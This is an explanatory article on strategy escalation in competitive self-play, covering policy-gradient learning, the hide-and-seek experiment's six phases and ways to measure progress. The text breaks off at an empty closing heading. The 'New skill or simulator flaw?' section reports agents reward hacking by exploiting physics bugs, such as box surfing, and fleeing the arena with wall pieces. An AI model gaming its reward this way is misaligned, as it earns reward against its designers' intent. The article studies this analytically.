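# Strategy escalation in competitive self-play: general skill, cycles and narrow exploits

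## How self-play training works

In competitive self-play, an artificial agent learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit it with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. Unlike in most machine learning, the task keeps changing, because the opponent improves whenever the agent does, and a strategy that used to win may start to lose. This can lead to strategy escalation, in which each new strategy defeats the opponent's previous one and forces the opponent to find another. Escalation may build general skill, but it may also cycle through the same strategies or end in tricks that work against only one opponent.

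### Policy, reward and update

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It usually gives each possible action a probability instead of picking one, so the agent tries different moves in the same position.

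In a competitive game, the reward is the score, which can be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward. If the reward comes only at the end of a fifty-move game, the learner has to work out which moves were responsible for it. Tesauro (1995) calls this problem temporal credit assignment in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*.

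Policy-gradient methods deal with this statistically. After a batch of games, the algorithm subtracts the expected result from each actual result to get the advantage, A. If A is positive, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions taken in that game slightly more probable; if A is negative, it makes them slightly less probable. The weights move in the direction of the average of A × ∇ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. A good move in a lost game is discouraged along with the bad moves around it, but over thousands of games good moves turn up more often in wins, so these errors largely cancel.

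### The loop

Against a fixed opponent this would be ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-play adds a fourth step to the usual three:

1. Play: the current policy plays a batch of games against a copy or an earlier version of itself.
2. Score: the rules of the game decide who won, and each side receives its reward.
3. Update: the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make winning play more probable.
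4. Replace the opponent: the updated policy takes the opponent's place, or joins a store of possible opponents, and the loop begins again.

Systems differ most in the fourth step. In TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program, a single network chose the moves for both sides, so every update changed both players at once. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, instead kept a champion network and made challengers by adding small random changes to its weights. When a challenger won, they moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards the challenger's. A few games are weak evidence of which of two nearly equal players is stronger, so replacing the champion outright could have put a "lucky novice" in its place.

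A more general version draws training opponents from a set of stored policies, called the opponent pool. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, each round trains a new policy against opponents from the pool, adds it to the pool, measures how the members perform, and recalculates how often each should serve as an opponent.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the terms of game theory

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if the winner scores +1, the loser scores −1 and both score 0 for a tie.

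A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. The best response to a player who always plays rock is paper. Paper is also the best response to a player who plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, paper averages +0.3 a game against this player, while rock averages −0.1 and scissors −0.2.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each shape at random one third of the time. Every strategy has an average payoff of zero against that mixture, so neither player can gain by switching.

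Game theorists call a game transitive if, whenever strategy A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The strategies can then be ranked from worst to best. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive because its three pure strategies form a cycle, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first.

Suppose two learners play rock-paper-scissors, and each in turn switches to the best response to the other's current strategy. If one plays rock, the other learns paper; the first then switches to scissors, and the second to rock. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, coined the word autocurriculum for a sequence of new tasks that learning agents create for one another by changing their behaviour. An autocurriculum does not necessarily lead to progress. Their example of one that does not is rock-paper-scissors,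 where the sequence "endlessly chases its own tail". The cycle continues even though every switch is the right response to the opponent's current strategy, because the game has no best pure strategy.

### Why an equal opponent teaches most

Let p be the agent's chance of winning, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average result is then p. A win exceeds the average by 1 − p and a loss falls short of it by p, and these two differences are the advantages that drive the update. Their average square is the variance of the result:

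p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the variance is 0.25, the highest it can be. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. An agent that wins 99 games in 100 gets an advantage of only 0.01 from each win, and has one loss in a hundred games to learn from. An agent that loses 99 in 100 is in the same position with the signs reversed. (Scoring a loss as −1 instead of 0 multiplies every variance by four and leaves the peak where it was.)

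The same arithmetic holds for any task with a pass-or-fail result. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a study of training language models on such tasks, gives the chance that N attempts include at least one success and one failure as 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the pass rate. For eight attempts, the chance is over 99% at p = 0.5 and under 8% at p = 0.99. If every attempt in a batch passes or every attempt fails, the batch is useless to an algorithm that compares each result with the batch average, because every advantage is zero.

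How much this affects the speed of learning is harder to settle. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that for several common algorithms the improvement from one update cannot exceed p(1 − p) times a further factor, but the actual improvement may be much smaller. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) explicitly notes that the variance argument does not prove that learning is fastest at p = 0.5, although a target of 0.5 did best in its experiments. In a game of pure coin-tossing, for example, p is always 0.5 and the variance is always at its peak, yet there is nothing to learn. An equal opponent helps only to the extent that the players' choices, rather than luck, decide who wins.

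Pollack and Blair tested this idea by training backgammon networks against fixed opponents taken from different stages of an earlier run. They measured progress by games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good public program. Against a weak opponent, the networks learned quickly while they were winning about half their games, then slowed as they won more. Learning against a strong opponent was very slow until the networks' chance of winning approached one half. Networks that trained against the current champion outperformed all of these. Each curve averages only four runs, and the changing opponent had an advantage besides its level, because its weaknesses changed too quickly for the learner to build its whole game around them. Still, learning against the fixed opponents slowed and sped up as the p(1 − p) argument predicts.

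Self-play provides this match automatically, because a copy of the agent is always about as good as the agent. The arithmetic explains why matched opponents keep the learning signal strong, but it doesn't show that the agent will keep getting better overall. Two matched players of rock-paper-scissors, for example, can keep switching moves to counter each other forever without improving. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) call the result of self-play a "perfect curriculum" in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, which is a stronger claim than the arithmetic supports.

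### From arms races to autocurricula

The idea that competitors drive each other's development comes from biology. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how an adaptation in predators changes the selection pressure on their prey, which may then evolve a counter-adaptation, and so on in a runaway escalation. The paper also lists possible outcomes. One side may drive the other to extinction or reach an optimum that its rival cannot, both may settle at a local optimum, or the race may cycle continuously with no stable end.

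A 1994 computer simulation ran a race of this kind between virtual creatures, evolving both their bodies and the networks that controlled them. Pairs of creatures had eight simulated seconds to gain control of a cube. Some evolved to push the opponent away, others to cover the cube or carry it off. Some counter-strategies exploited one specific weakness, and a minor adaptation defeated them within a few generations. Others defeated the original strategy permanently, so the losing species had to evolve a new one. In some runs the lead switched many times, and in at least one run a species never evolved a successful counter-strategy.

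Arthur Samuel used self-play in a checkers program in 1959 and Donald Michie used it in a tic-tac-toe learner in 1961, but the field largely gave it up. Pollack and Blair recall that such learners usually developed eccentric, brittle strategies that did badly against experts. TD-Gammon revived the method in the early 1990s for backgammon. Its network estimated the expected outcome of a position, and after each move the learning rule shifted the earlier estimates towards the newer one. The network began with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a version with no built-in knowledge of good play had reached a strong intermediate level. With hand-crafted features added to its input, and later a short look-ahead search, the program came close to the best human players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session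 to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Tesauro reports that after the program's analysis rated an alternative higher, experts dropped an opening move that had been nearly universal for 30 years.

Tesauro did not expect this to carry over to every game. In backgammon, the dice lead to positions that neither player would have chosen. In a game without chance, a program training against itself might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a "horrible strategy" that seems to work only because its opponent uses it too. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

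Pollack and Blair credited the game itself even more. Their crude method of random changes, without Tesauro's learning rule, produced a network that won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL. They also found that in backgammon each side typically keeps between a 15% and an 85% chance of winning while the two sides' pieces can still hit each other, so nearly every move has consequences to learn from. In games such as chess or tic-tac-toe, by contrast, two matched learners can fall into a kind of collusion, where both play for draws or repeat one style and neither exposes the other's faults. Pollack and Blair called these outcomes "mediocre stable states".

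By 2019, self-play had produced champion programs in Go and chess. That year, Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed it as an answer to a wider problem, which is that an agent alone in a fixed environment runs out of things to learn. They imagine a solitaire version of Go in which one player places black stones to surround territory. The best plan is to line the edge of the board, and an agent that has found this plan has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces a game that has occupied people for millennia. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues adopted Leibo and colleagues' term "autocurricula" and explicitly linked it to the evolutionary arms races described by Dawkins and Krebs.

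### General skill, cycles and narrow counters

Training against adapting opponents can produce general skill, which also works against opponents and in situations the agent did not meet in training. It can also produce a cycle, in which strategies replace one another until an old one wins again, or a narrow counter, which beats particular opponents by exploiting their weaknesses but is of little use against others.

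A single run can produce general skill, cycles and narrow exploits. In Pollack and Blair's main backgammon run, later networks did steadily better against three benchmark networks saved at different stages, which suggests a real gain in skill. Yet many challengers won by changing only a few of the champion's moves to exploit a weakness, and Pollack and Blair suspected that the population also contained many cycles. In self-play, the win rate against the current opponent stays near one half in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them, and progress has to be measured another way.

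## Strategy and counter-strategy in hide-and-seek

The clearest example of strategy escalation is a simulated game of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues built at OpenAI. Over hundreds of millions of games, two teams of agents went through six phases of strategy and counter-strategy. For example, hiders learned to build forts from boxes, and seekers then learned to climb into them with ramps. The agents got no reward for using boxes or ramps.

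### What counts as escalation

Strategy escalation is a sequence of strategies s₁, s₂, s₃, …, in which the two sides take turns introducing a new one. Each new strategy sₖ₊₁ must do well against sₖ, unlike the same side's previous strategy, sₖ₋₁, which did badly. sₖ₊₁ must also do well enough that the other side gains by giving up sₖ.

This definition compares only neighbours in the sequence, so it does not guarantee progress. Even the endless cycle of rock-paper-scissors satisfies it.

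A rising rating is not enough to show escalation. Rating systems such as Elo estimate a player's strength from the results of games. Baker and colleagues point out that a higher rating can show that an agent has improved on its earlier versions, but not whether it found a new strategy or got better at an old one. A seeker that only learns to steer better also gains rating points. Reward is even less informative because a team can score well through its own skill or because its opponents play badly, as Kanitscheider and Edwards note in *AutoDIME* (2022). Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked in place. These measures are also incomplete, since the distance a box moves, for instance, does not show which way it went.

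Escalation also differs from curriculum learning, in which a person or a program chooses the training tasks, usually from easy to hard. Escalation is a kind of autocurriculum, meaning that the tasks arise without anyone choosing them.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a curriculum can speed up learning without any escalation in strategy. In its example, two players play up to n rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the first player scores only by winning every round. With random play this happens once in 3ⁿ games, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds, so a learner that always starts from round one almost never sees a reward. The paper's curriculum instead starts the learner in the last round, then in the second-to-last, and so on back to the first. The number of games needed then grows in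 proportion to n instead of 3ⁿ. The best strategy is the same random mixture in every round, so neither player's strategy forces the other to develop a new one.

### The game

Each game of hide-and-seek, called an episode, lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps (40% of the episode), the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. At every later step, each hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, so a well-hidden hider still loses a point when a teammate is in view. Each seeker gets the opposite reward. An agent that strays outside an 18-metre square gets −10.

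The arena holds one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and immovable walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. An agent can push itself along the floor, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent detects objects and other agents only if they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. Its 30 range sensors give it rough distances in all directions.

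All the agents use the same network, which receives each agent's team as part of its input. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent separate weights, all six phases still appeared, but training took more games.

### The six phases

In the first phase, the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away and use walls as cover. Running is a weak defence against seekers that keep searching, and hiders that rely on it make little use of their 96-step head start.

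After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to use that time to build forts. They pushed boxes together or against walls, locked them and stayed inside. Teammates often split the work, each bringing a box to the building site. Chasing no longer worked, because the seekers couldn't see into a closed fort or unlock its walls.

The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to drag a ramp to the fort, run up it and jump in. The hiders needed only about 10 million more episodes to respond. During the preparation phase, they moved both ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there, then built their fort far away. This seemed to remove the seekers' only useful tool, and Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end there.

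After 380 million episodes in total, however, the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp and step onto the box. They then rode the box to the fort and jumped inside. The researchers called this box surfing. It works because agents in the simulator move by applying a force to themselves, even when they aren't touching the ground. If an agent grips the box under its feet, the box moves with it. A real person standing on a crate couldn't move it across the floor this way, because they would have nothing outside the crate to push against.

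The hiders responded by locking every box as well as the ramps before they built their fort. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that this defence against surfing appeared after 458 million games. It also reports that surfing surprised the OpenAI team, though the first four phases had not.

The hiders learned to defend against ramps in 10 million episodes, while the seekers took about 270 million to overcome that defence by surfing, probably because they had more to discover. The hiders already knew how to drag and lock objects during the preparation phase and only had to do the same with ramps. Surfing takes several steps in the right order, and most of them earn no reward unless the seeker completes the rest.

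Surf defence fits the definition of escalation less well than the earlier phases, because it only partly defeats surfing. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered this defence. Baker and colleagues attribute this to a lack of time, since teams of one or two hiders often could not lock all the boxes before the seekers were free to move. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

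### What the progression depended on

The escalation needed large-scale training. Each update used a batch of 64,000 stretches of play, each ten time steps long. With this batch size, the agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, in 34 hours. Halving the batch to 32,000 made little difference to the number of episodes needed. Baker and colleagues report that training never converged at 16,000 or 8,000, but OpenAI's post about the experiment says only that these runs did not reach ramp defence in the allotted number of episodes, so longer runs might have succeeded. Small batches may have failed because a policy-gradient update averages over the batch, and a few lucky uses of a ramp are easily lost in the noise of a small sample.

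Training also relied on information that the agents never had during play. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected result used to calculate each advantage. Baker and colleagues gave this network the full state of the arena, including objects and opponents hidden from the agent. When they limited it to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never progressed beyond ramp use.

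Variety in the arena mattered too. Baker and colleagues removed sources of randomness step by step, keeping the batch size the same:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
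| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Even one hider and one seeker, with seven boxes of fixed shape, went through all six phases when the walls were random, but they reached only two without walls. In some of the runs without walls, the hiders never built a fort and instead ran away, carrying boxes as movable shields.

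Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps new strategies emerge. The table only partly supports this, because the runs with fewer phases have no interior walls, and removing the walls changes the game itself as well as how much it varies. A hider that can use an existing wall needs fewer boxes to close a fort, so a half-learned version of the strategy starts to work sooner. The experiment had no runs with interior walls fixed in the same place in every game, which would have separated the two effects.

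Some smaller design adjustments could greatly increase the training required, such as changing the minimum number of elongated boxes or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely visited. These agents moved boxes a good deal when novelty was measured only by box positions, but much less when it was measured by everything they could observe. Their handling of objects looked undirected. In this environment, and with the exploration methods tried, rewarding novelty alone did not lead agents to build anything like the hiders' shelters.

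### Different rules, different strategies

Baker and colleagues also built a simpler arena, the quadrant environment, which has one room in a corner with one or two doors. The first four phases appeared there too, but with different tactics. The hiders blocked the doors with boxes, and the seekers used a ramp to get over the room's walls. Because agents cannot lock ramps in this version, the hiders pulled the ramp into the room before sealing the doors. This also left the seekers without a ramp for climbing onto a box, which may be why surfing did not follow.

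In another version, hiders earned extra points for eating food in the middle of the arena, but only while they were all hidden. They learned to build their fort around the food. Baker and colleagues then made the food disappear when a hider reached it and reappear elsewhere in a central square, so that only a fort around the whole square would secure it. When the sides of the square were a sixth as long as those of the arena, the hiders learned to build this fort after about 15 billion samples of play. At a fifth, they needed 45 billion. At a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves, which was easier but earned less than the larger fort would have.

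The food-protection game, in which visibility did not count, had the most unexpected result. Two seekers tried to collect 50 pieces of food, gaining 3 points for each, and three hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Only the hiders could move for the first 100 of the 200 steps, and the hiders could not move for the last 60. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible.

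The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with elongated boxes. Two hiders did the pushing, while the third followed at a distance and fetched a box to close the trap without blocking the others' way out. This strategy emerged after about 70 billion samples of play. A penalty kept hiders away from the outer walls after the preparation phase. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty, the trap appeared in half the time, and one hider stayed inside with the seekers. When Baker and colleagues applied it throughout the game, the hiders took twice as long and learned to push the seekers from a distance, using a long box as a tool.

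Trapping the seekers did not require a physics error, because the rules stopped the seekers from moving themselves but did not stop other agents from moving them. Competition can end an escalation as well as drive it. A seeker that begins every scoring period behind locked boxes can try very little, so it has little chance of discovering a counter-strategy.

### New skill or simulator flaw?

Agents also found exploits outside the six phases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, classes the hide-and-seek exploits as reward hacking, which means earning reward in an effective but unintended way. The earliest version of the arena had no boundary, and hiders learned to pick up a piece of wall and run away forever while holding it between themselves and the seekers. In response, the researchers enclosed the arena and penalised agents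 that left it. Hiders also found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle passed through the wall and out of the game.

Dharna and colleagues write that endless running meant the hiders always won. The technology site Packt Hub, which summarised OpenAI's post in 2019, describes this running as a rare outcome of training without the penalty. It also reports that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

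Four of the six phases (chasing, forts, ramp use and ramp defence) would survive if someone corrected the physics, because they rely on moving, grabbing, locking and climbing, which the designers built in on purpose. The last two phases depend on the flaw. Surfing would disappear, and without it the hiders would have little reason to lock the boxes they did not need for the fort, even though locking is an intended action. A more accurate simulator might therefore have produced only four phases.

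Surfing still took skill, since the seekers had to combine a box, a locked ramp and a ride across the arena into one plan. It also works against any hiders who leave a suitable box unlocked, so it is not a narrow counter. However, it is useful only in environments where agents can push themselves through the air. The reward measured only who could see whom, so it could not distinguish surfing from climbing a ramp. Only people who know what the simulator was meant to allow can make that distinction.

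The first four phases also do not show that the agents understood tools in general. The agents found each strategy over millions of games, and their training gave mixed results in tests on other tasks. In Quanta Magazine's article, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asks whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to enable them to handle situations they have never met. Baker and colleagues consider the game's strategy space bounded and do not expect it to produce more than the six phases.

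### Replications and extensions

The first four phases have appeared again outside OpenAI. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, used the same environment, network design and learning settings on their own training system. Their agents progressed from running and chasing to forts, ramp use and ramp defence, up to five times faster than OpenAI's. In an arena twice the size, which nobody had tried before, the agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence on the same hardware. Mei and colleagues do not report surfing, which depends on the physics flaw, so their results support only the phases before it.

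Chen and colleagues obtained all four phases in the quadrant environment using half as many samples as ordinary self-play. Their program stores situations from earlier games and restarts play from those where its predictions of the result are changing quickly or uncertain. While the hiders are learning to build forts, for example, it favours starting with a hider already close to a box. Agents still need new strategies because of what their opponents do, but this curriculum of starting situations helps them find those strategies sooner.

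A smaller project gives weaker support. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) report that their agents, which could fly, showed running and chasing as well as fort building. They also stress the role of reward design and of a curriculum that taught basic skills, so competition was not the only influence on what the agents learned.

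Kanitscheider, who had worked on the original experiment, and Edwards tested how reliably the phases appear. They doubled the episode length to 160 steps and enlarged the quadrant arena from 6 to 9 metres, which makes an agent less likely to discover a useful way to move an object by chance. They did at least eight training runs under each condition. With random starting positions, every run soon reached fort building, but only 60% reached ramp use and 25% reached ramp defence.

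The researchers then added a teacher, another learning agent that chose where the boxes and the ramp started. In one version, the teacher earned reward when two separately initialised value functions disagreed about the likely result, a sign that the players still had something to learn. All of these runs reached ramp use, and 89% reached ramp defence. In another version, the teacher earned reward when the result differed from the prediction, and every run reached both phases.

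Opponents do not always push each other forward, because a strategy can make a counter-strategy valuable without making it easy to find. In all of the runs with random starting positions, the hiders' forts gave the seekers a reason to use the ramp, but in four out of ten the seekers never discovered how. The original experiment had only three runs, and all of them reached six phases, so it could not show how often an escalation stalls.

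Escalation was just as unreliable in a battle game. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) describes an evolutionary method that alternately improves the two sides of a contest. In one run, the Red side's use of attacks on the weakest archer rose from 0% to 40% over 16 generations, while the Blue side's use of healing for archers rose from 1% to 30%. Neither action was significant in the other two runs. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) extend the method to other games, including a cat-and-mouse game. They cite hide-and-seek as an artificial arms race, but note that few methods evolve both sides because the process is hard to sustain.

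*AgentGarten* (2026), the most recent return to hide-and-seek, uses a very different kind of agent. Its one hider and one seeker rely on a pretrained model that already has general knowledge of the world. The hider prepares the arena, and then the seeker takes its turn. Both see only first-person images and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews its own play and adds written lessons to a file for the next round.

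Hiders were building shelters from panels by round 4, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, within 50 games. In one game, a seeker's first jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. In 2019, the same strategies took 25 million and 100 million episodes to appear, but *AgentGarten* warns against treating the difference as a measure of efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random weights and had to discover what a ramp could do, whereas the pretrained agents already knew about ramps and shelters and had to learn to use them in this arena. Their training text may also have included accounts of the original experiment. The result is therefore better evidence of how fast an agent can put a known idea into practice than of whether pressure from an opponent leads to new ones.

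## How to tell progress from mere change

In hide-and-seek, people could watch the agents build forts and count the boxes they locked. Most games have no such visible milestones, so researchers need a numerical measure of whether agents are improving. The win rate during self-play is not a suitable measure because it stays near one half whether the agents improve together, stay the same or cycle through the same strategies.

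### The Red Queen problem

Biologists met this difficulty first. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen reported that, within each group for which there were data, species went extinct at a constant rate. This was surprising because species that accumulate useful adaptations should become less likely to go extinct. He proposed that an improvement in one species makes life worse for its competitors, which then adapt too. The idea is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay where she is.

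Computer simulations of coevolution, in which populations evolve against each other, have the same problem. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call graphs of scores against current opponents "effectively meaningless".

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed measuring progress by testing individuals against their opponents' ancestors, which is possible in simulation because a computer can save every generation. After the run, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one. The results are plotted on a triangular grid shaded by margin of victory, called a CIAO plot ("current individual versus ancestral opponent"). Steady progress appears as a smooth gradient, because individuals beat older opponents by larger margins. A regular cycle appears as diagonal stripes, because individuals beat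 recent opponents, lose to somewhat older ones and beat still older ones.

Real plots are often harder to read. Of 22 published examples that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork like tartan. None had regular stripes. Some researchers had taken tartan as a sign of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested this by evolving populations of rock-paper-scissors players. In the simplest version, the players completed a cycle about every 40 generations, which produced clear stripes. But both irregular cycling and random drift could produce tartan, so the plot alone is not enough to distinguish them. Tracking what the agents do, such as which move the best players prefer, also helps.

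A master tournament extends the grid to future opponents by pitting every generation's champion against every champion from the other side, which takes N² contests for N generations. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon cut the number of contests to a hundredth by sampling every tenth generation of a 500-generation run. Their creatures competed for a cube, as in the 1994 simulation of virtual creatures. The grid makes it easy to spot forgetting, where later champions can no longer beat opponents that an earlier one could. In one run, only two of the 50 sampled champions on one side could beat a particular group of three opponents, and the champions sampled just after them could not.

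### Four agents

The invented figures below show how the measures can disagree. Agents 1 to 4 are successive versions from one training run, and the outsider comes from a separate run. Each row gives one agent's win rates against the opponents listed across the top.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | – | 30% | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Agent 2 | 70% | – | 30% | 20% | 40% |
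| Agent 3 | 60% | 70% | – | 30% | 60% |
| Agent 4 | 20% | 80% | 70% | – | 55% |

Each new agent beats its predecessor 70% of the time, but this isn't steady progress, because agent 4 loses 80% of its games to agent 1. Agent 3 beats agent 1, agent 4 beats agent 3, and agent 1 beats agent 4, so the three form a cycle. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption can fail in games that are not transitive.

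Each agent's lowest win rate against any past version shows the problem. It is 70% for agent 2, 60% for agent 3 and only 20% for agent 4. An average would hide this drop, because agent 4 wins 57% of its games against its three predecessors overall. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar also faced "all previous players in the league", according to *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022).

The lowest win rate is sensitive to chance when there are many past versions. If an agent has an even chance against each of 100 past versions and plays 100 games against each, it will probably score below 40% against at least one by luck alone. The measure also misses any weakness that none of the past versions exploits.

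Counting the past opponents an agent beats is less informative because it ignores which ones they are. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives an example in which strategy A defeats 499 of 500 opponents and B defeats 498, so A ranks higher even if B beats A. The paper uses a dominance tournament, in which a new agent counts as an advance only if it beats every earlier agent that counted as one. In the table, agents 2 and 3 qualify, but agent 4 does not because it loses to agent 1.

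### Elo and TrueSkill

Elo gives each player a single rating, r, and predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. After each game, the winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where P is the predicted chance of that win and K is a constant such as 16 or 32. An unexpected win therefore moves the ratings more than an expected one.

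If agents 1 to 4 play each other equally often and their average rating is 1,000, their ratings settle near 1,000, 947, 1,018 and 1,035. Agent 4 ranks highest, and Elo gives it a 55% chance of beating agent 1, but agent 4 wins only 20% of those games. Elo fits each player's total score, so it cannot represent a cycle.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) found this error among real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy-network version always beat a program called Zen, but Zen beat the value-network version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. An extended rating with extra numbers for cyclic relationships predicted all three winners.

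Ratings also depend on which other agents are in the pool. Adding an exact copy of agent 1 to the example moves agent 4 from first place to joint last, although no agent plays differently. Near-copies can distort ratings too, which matters in self-play because successive saved versions are often very similar.

Elo can predict results badly even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo ratings that match the first two results predict that A beats C only 57% of the time, because the rating gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

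TrueSkill is a related system that also estimates how uncertain each player's rating is. It still places each player on a single scale of skill, so it has the same trouble with cycles.

### Comparing whole populations

When no single agent is best, it can make more sense to compare sets of agents. Relative population performance, which Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues introduced, treats the comparison as a game. Each side picks an agent from its own population, at random if that helps, and both choose as well as they can. The measure is the expected result at the Nash equilibrium of this game:

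v(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ Aᵢⱼ qⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ can be agent i's win rate against agent j minus one half, and pᵢ and qⱼ are the probabilities with which the two sides choose those agents. A positive value means population P is stronger.

In the example, agents 1 to 4 together score +0.033 against agents 1 to 3. The larger population can play agent 3 five times in six and agent 4 otherwise, which wins at least 53.3% of games whatever the smaller population does. Agent 4 is therefore a useful addition even though it is not a better player overall. It scores −0.3 on its own against agents 1 to 3, because the smaller population can always play agent 1.

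Adding an agent can never lower a population's score, so the measure does not detect forgetting as long as the old agents stay in the population. Counting the old agents can change how a training method ranks. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues compared four methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide coins among several areas and whoever wins more areas wins. Self-play did worst when they counted only its final agent, but it slightly outperformed two of the other methods when they counted every agent it had produced.

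The measure also doesn't cover strategies that neither population contains. In a population that contains only rock and paper, for example, paper looks like the best strategy, even though scissors would beat it.

### Opponents from outside the run

Past versions come from the same training history, so they may share gaps. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes progress against current opponents (local), past opponents (historical) and all possible opponents (global). Researchers can estimate global progress with held-out opponents, which the agent never met in training and which usually come from independent runs. The outsider in the table is one such opponent. The win rate against it rises from 30% for agent 1 to 60% for agent 3, then falls to 55% for agent 4. The run did produce some general skill, but its last step showed no further gain against this opponent.

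Historical progress does not always bring global progress. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predators and prey in two ways. In one version the agents faced only the latest opposing champion, and in the other they also faced earlier champions. Agents from the second version were much better at beating their ancestors' opponents, but in some tests they lost to agents from the first.

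Simione and Nolfi (2019) wrote that experiments in competitive coevolution had not yet shown long-term global progress. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* found it in simulated predator and prey robots. The study ran four training methods ten times each, then played the 40 best predators against the 40 best prey. All four methods produced global progress in the long term, but only one produced consistent improvement throughout. That method tested changes against opponents outside the current training set and discarded changes that helped only against opponents in the set.

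A good average score against held-out opponents can hide a serious weakness. One of the study's predators was generally effective, but a prey that moved back and forth made it spin harmlessly in place. A test set without that prey would not have revealed the flaw.

### The best possible opponent

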